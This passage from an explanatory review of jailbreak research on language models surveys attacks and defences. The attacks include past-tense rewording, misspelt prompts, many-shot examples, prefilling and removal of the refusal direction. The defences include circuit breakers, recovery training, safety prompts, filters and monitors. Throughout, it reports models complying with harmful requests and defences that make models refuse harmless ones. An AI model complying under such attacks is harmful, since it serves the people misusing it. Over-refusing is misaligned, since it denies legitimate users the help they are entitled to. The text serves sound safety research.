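To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They then tried past-tense versions of 50 other requests. Before this training, at least one of 20 tries had succeeded for 74% of requests. That share fell to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training data and to zero when they made up 5%. The model could evidently learn to refuse these requests from a modest number of examples.

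The version that reached zero also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind. The version with 2% refusals is better evidence, since it refused only 6% of the harmless requests.

Ready-made suffixes from GCG, a gradient-based search, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording, scored by the same judge, succeeded on 47% and 65% respectively. These results would be expected if developers had trained the newer model against GCG, which was already known, but not against the newer past-tense attack, though OpenAI's training data isn't public.

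It is less clear why refusals carry over to some unfamiliar requests and not others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which refusal training in English also worked in other languages. They suggest that a model represents the same sentence similarly in two languages but has to represent the past and present tenses differently. They didn't measure those representations. Their hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why the future tense made a less effective attack than the past tense, since a model must also represent the future differently from the present.

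Another explanation, suggested by summaries of reasoning from OpenAI's o1 models, is that the models learned too broad an exception for historical questions. In successful attacks, the summaries often included a note that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was about history. In those cases, the change of tense hadn't hidden the harm.

*ASGuard* (2025) looked for the past-tense weakness in attention heads. Some of the heads linked to the weakness also carried information about tense. However, the paper counted a head as carrying this information if a simple classifier could use it to tell past from present more than 50% of the time, so accuracy only slightly better than guessing was enough.

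Refusal training might also teach models to react to alarming words instead of harmful intentions. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that this happens because such words are easier to learn from than meaning. If so, a harmful request reworded to avoid them would get through. But when Kwon compared AdvBench requests with and without alarming words, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 100% of both. SmolLM2, a small model with weaker refusals, refused 66% of the requests with such words and 59% of those without. The words may matter more in harmless requests. Qwen refused 59% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8% of the ordinary ones. Some of that gap may be due to the two groups coming from different datasets.

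*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes a broader case for the generalisation account. It argues that reinforcement learning makes existing refusal behaviour more likely but does not remove the ability to write harmful content, so an unfamiliar prompt can still elicit that content. The argument is partly an analogy, because it draws on studies of how reinforcement learning affects reasoning.

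### Typing errors and tokens

Vega and colleagues use the same idea to explain why scattered spelling changes worked better than inserted strings. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, may treat "lemon" as one token but split "lmon" into two or three. The misspelt request is still readable, but its tokens may be unlike anything in the refusal training. An inserted string leaves most of the request's tokens unchanged.

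If refusal training causes the difference, it should be smaller on models without such training. Two of the three models that Vega and colleagues describe as unaligned fit this prediction. Scattered changes raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points more than inserted strings did on Mistral, and by 2.4 points more on Zephyr. But on Vicuna the difference was 8.6 points, about as large as on some of the safety-trained models. The Zephyr result is weak support because Zephyr already answered 85.6% of the unchanged requests, which left little room for either kind of change to raise the rate.

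Vega and colleagues do not settle the cause. Deleting letters changes the tokens, but it also damages words that might trigger a refusal and makes the request harder to understand. A cleaner test would keep every character the same and split the text into tokens in an unusual way. If the model then refused less often, the change in tokens would have to be the cause.

### The mixture account

Wei and colleagues offer a theory of why examples of compliance work. They write the probability of any text s as

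P(s) = λ P_H(s) + (1 − λ) P_S(s)

Here P_H is a harmful distribution, P_S is a safe one, and λ is the weight on the harmful one. Refusal training makes λ small but not zero. The theory makes three assumptions:

- Both distributions give every request the same probability, so a request alone doesn't shift the weights.
- Within each distribution, the reply depends only on the current request and not on the earlier conversation.
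- A typical harmful reply is more than e^Δ times as probable under P_H as under P_S, where Δ is a positive number. The reverse holds for a typical safe reply.

The result then follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds between two hypotheses. The odds of P_H against P_S start at λ/(1 − λ). Each harmful example multiplies them by at least e^Δ, so after k examples they are at least

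[λ / (1 − λ)] × e^(kΔ)

Let w be the weight that remains on the safe distribution. It can't exceed the inverse of these odds, so

w ≤ [(1 − λ) / λ] × e^(−kΔ) ≤ e^(−kΔ) / λ

The next reply now comes from (1 − w)P_H + wP_S. Its probabilities differ from those under P_H by w(P_S − P_H), and the sizes of these differences add up to at most 2w. If harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, the expected harmfulness of the reply is therefore within 2w of its value under P_H. To bring it within a chosen margin ε, it is enough that 2e^(−kΔ)/λ ≤ ε. Taking logarithms gives

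k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε)

Suppose the lemon-cake model starts with λ = 0.001, the margin ε is 0.1, and Δ is 2. The three logarithms are 0.69, 6.91 and 2.30, which add up to 9.90. Half of that is 4.95, so five harmful examples are enough. If each example multiplies the odds by exactly e², the weight on the harmful distribution changes as follows.

| Harmful examples | Weight on the harmful distribution |
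|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 28.8% |
| 4 | 74.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% |

For a defender who adds examples of refusals, the formula uses 1 − λ instead of λ. The middle logarithm falls to 0.001, the total to 3.00, and the required number of examples to 1.5, so two safe examples are enough. Wei and colleagues note that their defence did need fewer examples than their attack.

That doesn't mean two safe examples can cancel five harmful ones, because with λ = 0.001 the model is already well within the margin before anyone adds a safe example. If safe and harmful examples are equally strong, each safe one cancels only one harmful one, so the second safe example should help about as much as the first. On Vicuna, however, with ten harmful examples, the first safe example lowered the attack success rate from 87% to 59%, and the second lowered it only to 56%.

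### Does context change only the weights?

The assumption that neither distribution depends on earlier conversation is hard to defend, because a model also learns from examples what format to use, how long an answer should be and what subject to expect. It also implies that showing the same example five times would count as much as showing five different ones, although the repeats add little new information.

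A constant effect per example also fits the data poorly. If each example multiplied the odds of success by the same factor, the logarithm of the odds would rise by the same amount each time. The table below shows the average rise per example, calculated from the AdvBench success rates of Wei and colleagues. Dashes mark steps where a rate is missing or is 0%, which has no finite log-odds.

| Number of examples | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4 |
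|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 2.15 | – |
| From 1 to 5 | 0.56 | – |
| From 5 to 10 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| From 10 to 15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| From 15 to 20 | – | 0.03 |

On both models, later examples had less effect than earlier ones. A ceiling on the success rate could explain part of the slowdown, because even the harmful distribution might not produce a successful answer to every request. If GPT-4's ceiling were 82%, the rises would be 0.93 per example between five and ten examples and 0.61 between ten and fifteen, which is closer to constant. A ceiling near 90% wouldn't explain why Vicuna's first example had about four times the effect of each of the next four.

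The difference is larger with hundreds of examples. The theory predicts that, while the harmful weight is small, each additional example multiplies it by a constant. Anil and colleagues instead found a power law in their many-shot experiments, in which each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the success rate by a constant. Averaging may explain some of the difference. If the model stopped refusing each request suddenly, but at a different number of examples for each, the average success rate would still rise gradually.

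A more flexible Bayesian theory does better. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) includes separate terms for the starting weights, how efficiently the model learns and how probable each example is. The researchers fine-tuned models to suppress a behaviour, then tried to bring it back with examples, and their formulas accurately predicted when it would return. It therefore remains plausible that examples shift weights, even though the simple version of the theory gets the speed wrong.

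The simple version of the theory is harder to fit to newer models. In He and Li's tests, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers after 256 examples. With Δ = 2, the harmful distribution would dominate by then unless the starting weight λ were below about 10⁻²²². It is much more likely that newer training changed how the model responds to examples, which the theory treats as fixed.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

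None of the accounts distinguishes between a model that fails to detect harm and one that detects it but doesn't refuse. Recent interpretability research, which studies models' internal activity, suggests that both happen.

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and treat the difference as a direction along which a signal can be strong or weak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on two earlier findings of such directions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found a separate harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction.

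Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals in successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found that they varied with the type of attack. When the prompt gave the model a persona to play, the harm signal stayed strong and the refusal signal was weak. With PAIR, which rewrites prompts using feedback, the harm signal was weak and the refusal signal stayed strong. When the prompt disguised the request as code, both signals were weak.

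The code result fits the idea that an unfamiliar prompt hides the harm, but the persona result doesn't. PAIR's success is puzzling because the model complied despite a strong refusal signal, so the decision to refuse must depend on more than that signal. Under both the persona attack and PAIR, the harm signal returned strongly once the model was writing its answer, but the model kept going. This fits shallow alignment, since the signal came too late to change the reply.

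In a prefilling attack, the harm signal from the request can't change, because the model computes it before reaching the prefilled words. Kwon confirmed that this signal was strong in Qwen2.5 1.5B. On a scale from 0 to 1, requests that the model answered under attack averaged 0.975 for harm, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Kwon also took the average difference in internal activity between refusing and complying and added it to the model's activity during the early part of attacked replies. This restored refusals on 74% of new requests, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

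Researchers disagree about how much of a model is involved in refusing. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites studies that traced safety behaviour to 50 attention heads or 5% of neurons, and one that bypassed it by targeting a single neuron. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work that found several independent refusal directions. Kwon found no single direction in the Qwen models that predicted refusal well. Both sets of findings could be right, because disabling one essential part can break a mechanism that has many parts.

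### What remains unexplained

These findings describe what happens inside a model during an attack, but they don't predict which attacks will succeed. Biroli's experiments showed that two misspelt versions of the same request can differ by only a few letters and still have very different chances of success. The tokenisation hypothesis might explain such differences, but it doesn't predict which version will work.

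Differences between models are just as hard to predict. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, failed on GPT-4o but often succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the generalisation account, the explanation would be that the models were trained on different examples, but outsiders can't check that when companies keep their data private. Without the data, researchers may also reason in a circle, calling a prompt unfamiliar only because it worked.

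An open-weight model with published refusal examples would allow a fairer test. Researchers could measure how far each new prompt is from the nearest example, predict which prompts will succeed, and only then send them to the model.

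## Tests of defences

Developers can respond to these weaknesses by training the model differently, adding instructions or examples to its prompt, or placing filters and limits around it. Any of these defences can also make it refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of harmless requests that the defended model refuses.

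That share depends heavily on which harmless requests the researchers choose. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Llama 2 7B answered 99.3% of 1,000 ordinary instructions but only 72% of 50 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) attributes many such refusals to superficial cues, such as safety-related keywords, and adds that separate jailbreak detectors have the same trade-off. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the measured benefit of a defence also varies with how researchers define and detect a successful jailbreak.

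### Training against a known attack

The most direct defence is to train the model to refuse the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests, using the same 394 refusals each time and changing only the number of ordinary conversations mixed in. The numbers of conversations below are calculated from the proportions they report.

| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | Past-tense success, GPT-4 judge | Past-tense success, rule-based judge | Borderline harmless requests refused |
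|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 73% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 38% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 2% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 0% | 61% |

Eliminating the last successful attacks nearly quadrupled the wrong refusals, and higher proportions of refusals in the training data only added more. The 2% version still compares well with Llama 3 8B, where the attack succeeded for 27% of requests and the model refused 19% of the harmless ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more training data to improve the trade-off further.

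The samples are small. The test of the fine-tuned models used 50 requests, so 24% is 12 successes. The 74% must come from the full set of 100, because 50 requests can't produce 73% or 47%, the original model's rates under the other two judges. The experiment tested only direct and past-tense requests, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models would refuse other rewordings.

R2D2 shows how narrow such protection can be. It is a version of Zephyr 7B trained against 20-token GCG suffixes. Vega and colleagues added random suffixes of 5 to 50 characters to harmful requests (25 characters is about 22 tokens). R2D2 complied less often as the suffixes got longer, even somewhat beyond the training length, but its protection began to disappear with shorter ones. The researchers contrast this with image classifiers, where such training typically protects only against changes milder than those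 in the training data.

R2D2 also refused more harmless prompts as the suffix grew longer, up to about 25 characters. Many of these replies repeated the stock refusal from its training. Vega and colleagues suspect that the model had partly learned to refuse anything followed by a long enough string of nonsense. They suggest adding harmless prompts with random suffixes to the training data.

### Circuit breaking

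A developer can't train a model against every prompt. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead targeted the model's internal activity while it processes a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it.

Their method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let r be the original's internal representation of a text, a long list of numbers, and r′ the new model's. The training minimises

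c₁ × max(0, cos(r, r′)) + c₂ × ‖r − r′‖

The first term uses harmful texts. The cosine is 1 when r and r′ point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so this term pushes the new representation away from the one that produced the harmful answer. The second term uses harmless texts and keeps the two representations close. During training, c₁ falls to half its starting value, and c₂ rises from zero to that same value.

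Many of the harmful training texts contain only the answer, without the request. The model therefore learns to react to harmful content in its own reply, which is where a prefilling attack places it. When the defence works, the model refuses or its text becomes incoherent. The table shows success rates on HarmBench requests, and the last column covers prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

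| Model | Direct requests | Prefilling | PAIR | Translation | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.8% | 95.0% | 69.5% | 34.1% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breaking | 4.9% | 4.9% | 23.3% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 84.9% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 1.2% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 6.2% |

Prefilling went from the most successful attack in the table to one of the least successful. Llama 3 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts as before, though the increase was small in absolute terms. Zou and colleagues also tested R2D2 for comparison. Against it, GCG succeeded on only 7.8% of requests, but prefilling succeeded on 46.9% and PAIR on 59.9%.

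Vega and colleagues found that circuit breaking also helped against random changes to the prompt. It lowered the attack's average success rate on Mistral by 55.9 percentage points, from about 84% to 28%. The improvement on Llama 3 was much smaller, probably because Llama 3 already refused more often.

Independent tests confirmed the result for prefilling but found weaknesses against other attacks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that circuit breaking reduced prefilling success on Llama 3 8B from 86.8% to 0.6%. When the request was disguised as code, the success rate fell only from 87.1% to 45.7% on that model, and from 49.0% to 42.1% on Llama 2 7B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, concluded that the original study may have overestimated the protection against attacks that alter the numbers representing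 the prompt inside the model. These attacks require access to the weights, so the finding matters mainly for open-weight models.

Zou and colleagues found that circuit breaking lowered Llama 3's scores by half a point on average over six benchmarks, including a school mathematics test. Xie and colleagues report that its score on the same test fell from 75.4% to 42.8%. This drop is probably a copying error, because the mathematics and general-knowledge scores they give for this model are identical to those they give for Mistral with circuit breaking.

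### Teaching a model to recover

If refusal training affects little more than the first few tokens of a reply, a developer can add training examples in which the reply begins to comply and then refuses. For the lemon-cake model, such an example would list two ingredients and then decline to continue.

The 2024 study that measured shallow alignment trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun, using 256 harmful requests and a larger share of ordinary instructions. In half of the harmful examples, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and in the rest it came at the start. The success rate of attacks that prefilled five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with forty tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Attacks that varied the sampling settings succeeded on 11.3% of requests, down from 54.9%. The share of the model's ordinary answers that a judge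 preferred to an older model's fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, but this comparison tests answer quality and would reveal little about whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Xie and colleagues measured those refusals on 200 prompts from XSTest and a similar benchmark. They also tested DeepRefusal, their own extension of recovery training. During training, it removes the model's internal refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens with probability p, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. At p = 0, DeepRefusal is the same as plain recovery training.

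| Llama 3 8B with | Prefilling | Request disguised as code | GCG | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More refusal training | 82.7% | 58.8% | 62.0% | 39.5% |
| Recovery training (p = 0) | 3.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepRefusal, p = 0.1 | 0.0% | 14.0% | 34.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepRefusal, p = 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 22.0% | 23.5% |
| DeepRefusal, p = 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 28.5% |
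| DeepRefusal, p = 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

More of the usual refusal training had the worst results in this table. It left prefilling almost as successful as on the original model and caused twice as many wrong refusals as recovery training. On Llama 2, it raised prefilling success from 30.1% to 64.5%, while recovery training lowered it to 0.2%.

Recovery training did much less against the other two attacks. On Mistral, the code disguise succeeded on 86.5% of requests before recovery training and 92.5% after. DeepRefusal removed this weakness on Llama 3, but the model refused 28.5% of the harmless prompts instead of 20%. On Mistral, the code disguise still worked 73.5% of the time. These wrong-refusal rates may be higher on unfamiliar requests, because the training data included 500 other prompts from the same two benchmarks.

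### Safety instructions and examples of refusal

A system prompt can serve as a defence without further training. Vega and colleagues gave several models the system prompt that Llama 2's developer wrote for it, which asks for safe and honest answers. With this prompt, Llama 3 8B complied with 9.1% of unchanged requests instead of 23.6%. The most effective random change, deleting characters, raised the rate to 19.8%, compared with 40.0% for the most effective change without the prompt. On Llama 2 7B, the most effective changes reached 11.1% with the prompt and 29.8% without it. The prompt at least halved the attack's success rate on both models, but random changes still more than doubled the rate for unchanged requests. The test covered only harmful requests, so it is unknown how often the prompt causes wrong refusals.

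The In-Context Defence of Wei and colleagues puts one or two examples of a refused request before the conversation. The next table shows how the two-example version performed on AdvBench requests. The transfer attack used GCG suffixes optimised on other models.

| Model | Transferred GCG, undefended | Transferred GCG, defended | PAIR, undefended | PAIR, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 4% | 59% | 48% |
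| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 0% | 26% | 2% |
| Qwen 7B | 35% | 21% | 43% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

The defence did worse when the attacker could take it into account. With the safe examples in place during the search, GCG still succeeded on 75% of requests to Vicuna, down from 95%. When the attacker used ten examples of compliance and the defence used two examples of refusal, the attack succeeded on Vicuna 56% of the time. Wei and colleagues suggest placing the safe examples after the attacker's text instead of before it, but they didn't test this.

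They describe the defence as harmless because scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed and the extra text added at most 2% to the running time. Neither benchmark is designed to measure wrong refusals. A model that has just seen two refusals might well refuse a harmless question on a similar subject, and ordinary benchmark questions would rarely reveal this.

Later work tested how such examples combine with safety instructions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compared a role prompt, which describes the model as a safe assistant, with a task prompt, which defines the model's task as giving safe answers. They applied six jailbreak templates to each AdvBench request. The table gives the share of replies that the judge, a classifier model, did not label safe.

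| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role prompt and refusals | Task prompt | Task prompt and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 15.7% | 5.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.4% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 17.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.5% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 21.0% | 5.4% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 48.0% | 9.2% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 38.5% |

Both prompts helped every model. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding examples strengthens a role prompt and weakens a task prompt, but only the claim about the task prompt is well supported. They left the reasoning model out of the role prompt's average gains of about two points but included it in the task prompt's average losses. When all five models are included, examples of refusal make the role prompt 0.9 points worse on average. Across all four of their benchmarks, examples slightly weakened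 both prompts on average, though the effect varied widely between models.

When Wang and colleagues added three harmless example questions and answers to the task prompt, Qwen 7B gave unsafe replies 24.7% of the time, more often than with no defence. They suggest that the added text draws the model's attention away from the instruction.

They also report refusal rates on XSTest, but with the requests wrapped in jailbreaks. Refusing a harmless question inside a jailbreak may be reasonable, so those rates don't show how often the defences would make a model refuse ordinary users' requests.

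### Filters and limits on a service

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also check the model's inputs and outputs. The input filter on OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 would have let through about 15 of an attacker's 20 past-tense rewordings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had no access to the filter and didn't measure how many harmless requests it blocked.

Even a filter with a low error rate can block many legitimate requests, because nearly all requests to a public service are harmless. Suppose 100,000 people a day use the lemon-cake model and ten of them ask for a forbidden recipe. A filter that catches nine of the ten but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would turn away about 1,000 innocent users a day.

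A monitor can read the model's internal activity instead of its text. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers to check each token of the reply and replace the whole reply with a refusal if they flagged any token as harmful. They set the threshold so that the monitor refused about as many harmless prompts as circuit breaking did. On Llama 3, the better classifier cut the average attack success rate across five kinds of test from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breaking cut it to 3.1%. On Mistral, the rate fell from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breaking. The attacks weren't designed to evade the monitor, so these results probably overstate its protection.

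Companies can also remove the controls that some attacks need. A provider can prevent ordinary prefilling by not letting customers supply the start of a reply, but customers then lose a way to set the format of an answer. Zou and colleagues point out that major providers also let customers force the model to begin with a particular function call, a command that operates other software. This is similar to prefilling, so a provider that blocks only supplied text remains exposed to a related attack. In Zou and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking reduced compliance with harmful requests under forced function calls by more than 80%.

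Limiting the temperature would also prevent some jailbreaks. In tests by Howard and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 2.0 to 1.0 halved the share of refused prompts for which Qwen3.8 27B gave at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. A limit of 1.0 would cause no wrong refusals, but users who want more varied text could not set a higher temperature.

A company can look for signs of repeated attempts, such as a long run of refusals or many near-copies of one request. If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries, but only a 10% chance if the company steps in after ten. These are calculated figures rather than trial results. An attacker with several accounts would get more tries, and the rule would also catch some people with good reasons to ask again, such as a nurse rewording a refused question about overdoses. The company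 would step in too late to stop attacks that work in one or two tries, such as past-tense rewording on GPT-4o.

### Proposals for garbled text

Against random changes in particular, Vega and colleagues propose several cheap defences, none of which they tested:

- correcting spelling before the model sees the request
- having a model paraphrase the request
- splitting the text into tokens differently
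- rejecting text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds very improbable

Spelling correction would turn "lmon cke recipe" back into a request that the model is trained to refuse. It would not stop plain resampling, and it could damage harmless requests that contain computer code or unusual names. A perplexity filter might reject prompts from people who type badly. It would also miss most other simple jailbreaks; Wei and colleagues note that examples of compliance, for instance, consist of natural language.

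Random changes to a prompt can also serve as a defence. SmoothLLM, which Vega and colleagues describe, makes several randomly changed copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. It builds on the observation that many successful jailbreaks stop working after small changes. If each changed copy of a garbled prompt has a 30% chance of succeeding, the chance that more than half of ten copies succeed is about 5%. However, the service must then generate ten replies to every prompt, including harmless ones.

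### What an open-weight model can keep

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove these outer protections. A filter is a separate program that checks text going into or out of the model, and the model produces the same replies without it. Struppek and colleagues note that local users can disable such filters, so the developer of an open-weight model has to rely mainly on what the model learned in training. Safety instructions and examples of refusal are just as easy to leave out, because they are only text in the prompt.

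Defences trained into a model remain in its weights, but users can change those as well. Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction from models with each defence. Recovery training gave almost no protection on Llama 3, where the attack succeeded on 77.7% of requests. With circuit breaking, the attack succeeded on 1.2% of requests when they computed the direction from the defended model, and on 48.0% when they took it from the original. DeepRefusal, which trains models against this attack, kept the success rate below 1% on Llama 3, but the rate was 36.9% on Llama 2. Xie and colleagues did not test attacks that fine-tune the model on harmful examples. In the 2024 study of recovery training, the Llama 2 model that received the training remained vulnerable to those attacks.

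Developers can avoid relying on refusals by removing dangerous material from the training data. A jailbreak can only draw out what a model can produce, so this protection doesn't depend on how the attacker asks. It also doesn't cause the model to refuse harmless requests, although the model may become less useful for legitimate work on the same subject.

Removal is probably most effective where the danger lies in specific facts that appear in few documents. It should be less effective against hacking, which draws on general programming skill that a developer can't remove without ruining the model for ordinary work. In either case, a user who finds the missing material elsewhere can put it in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it.
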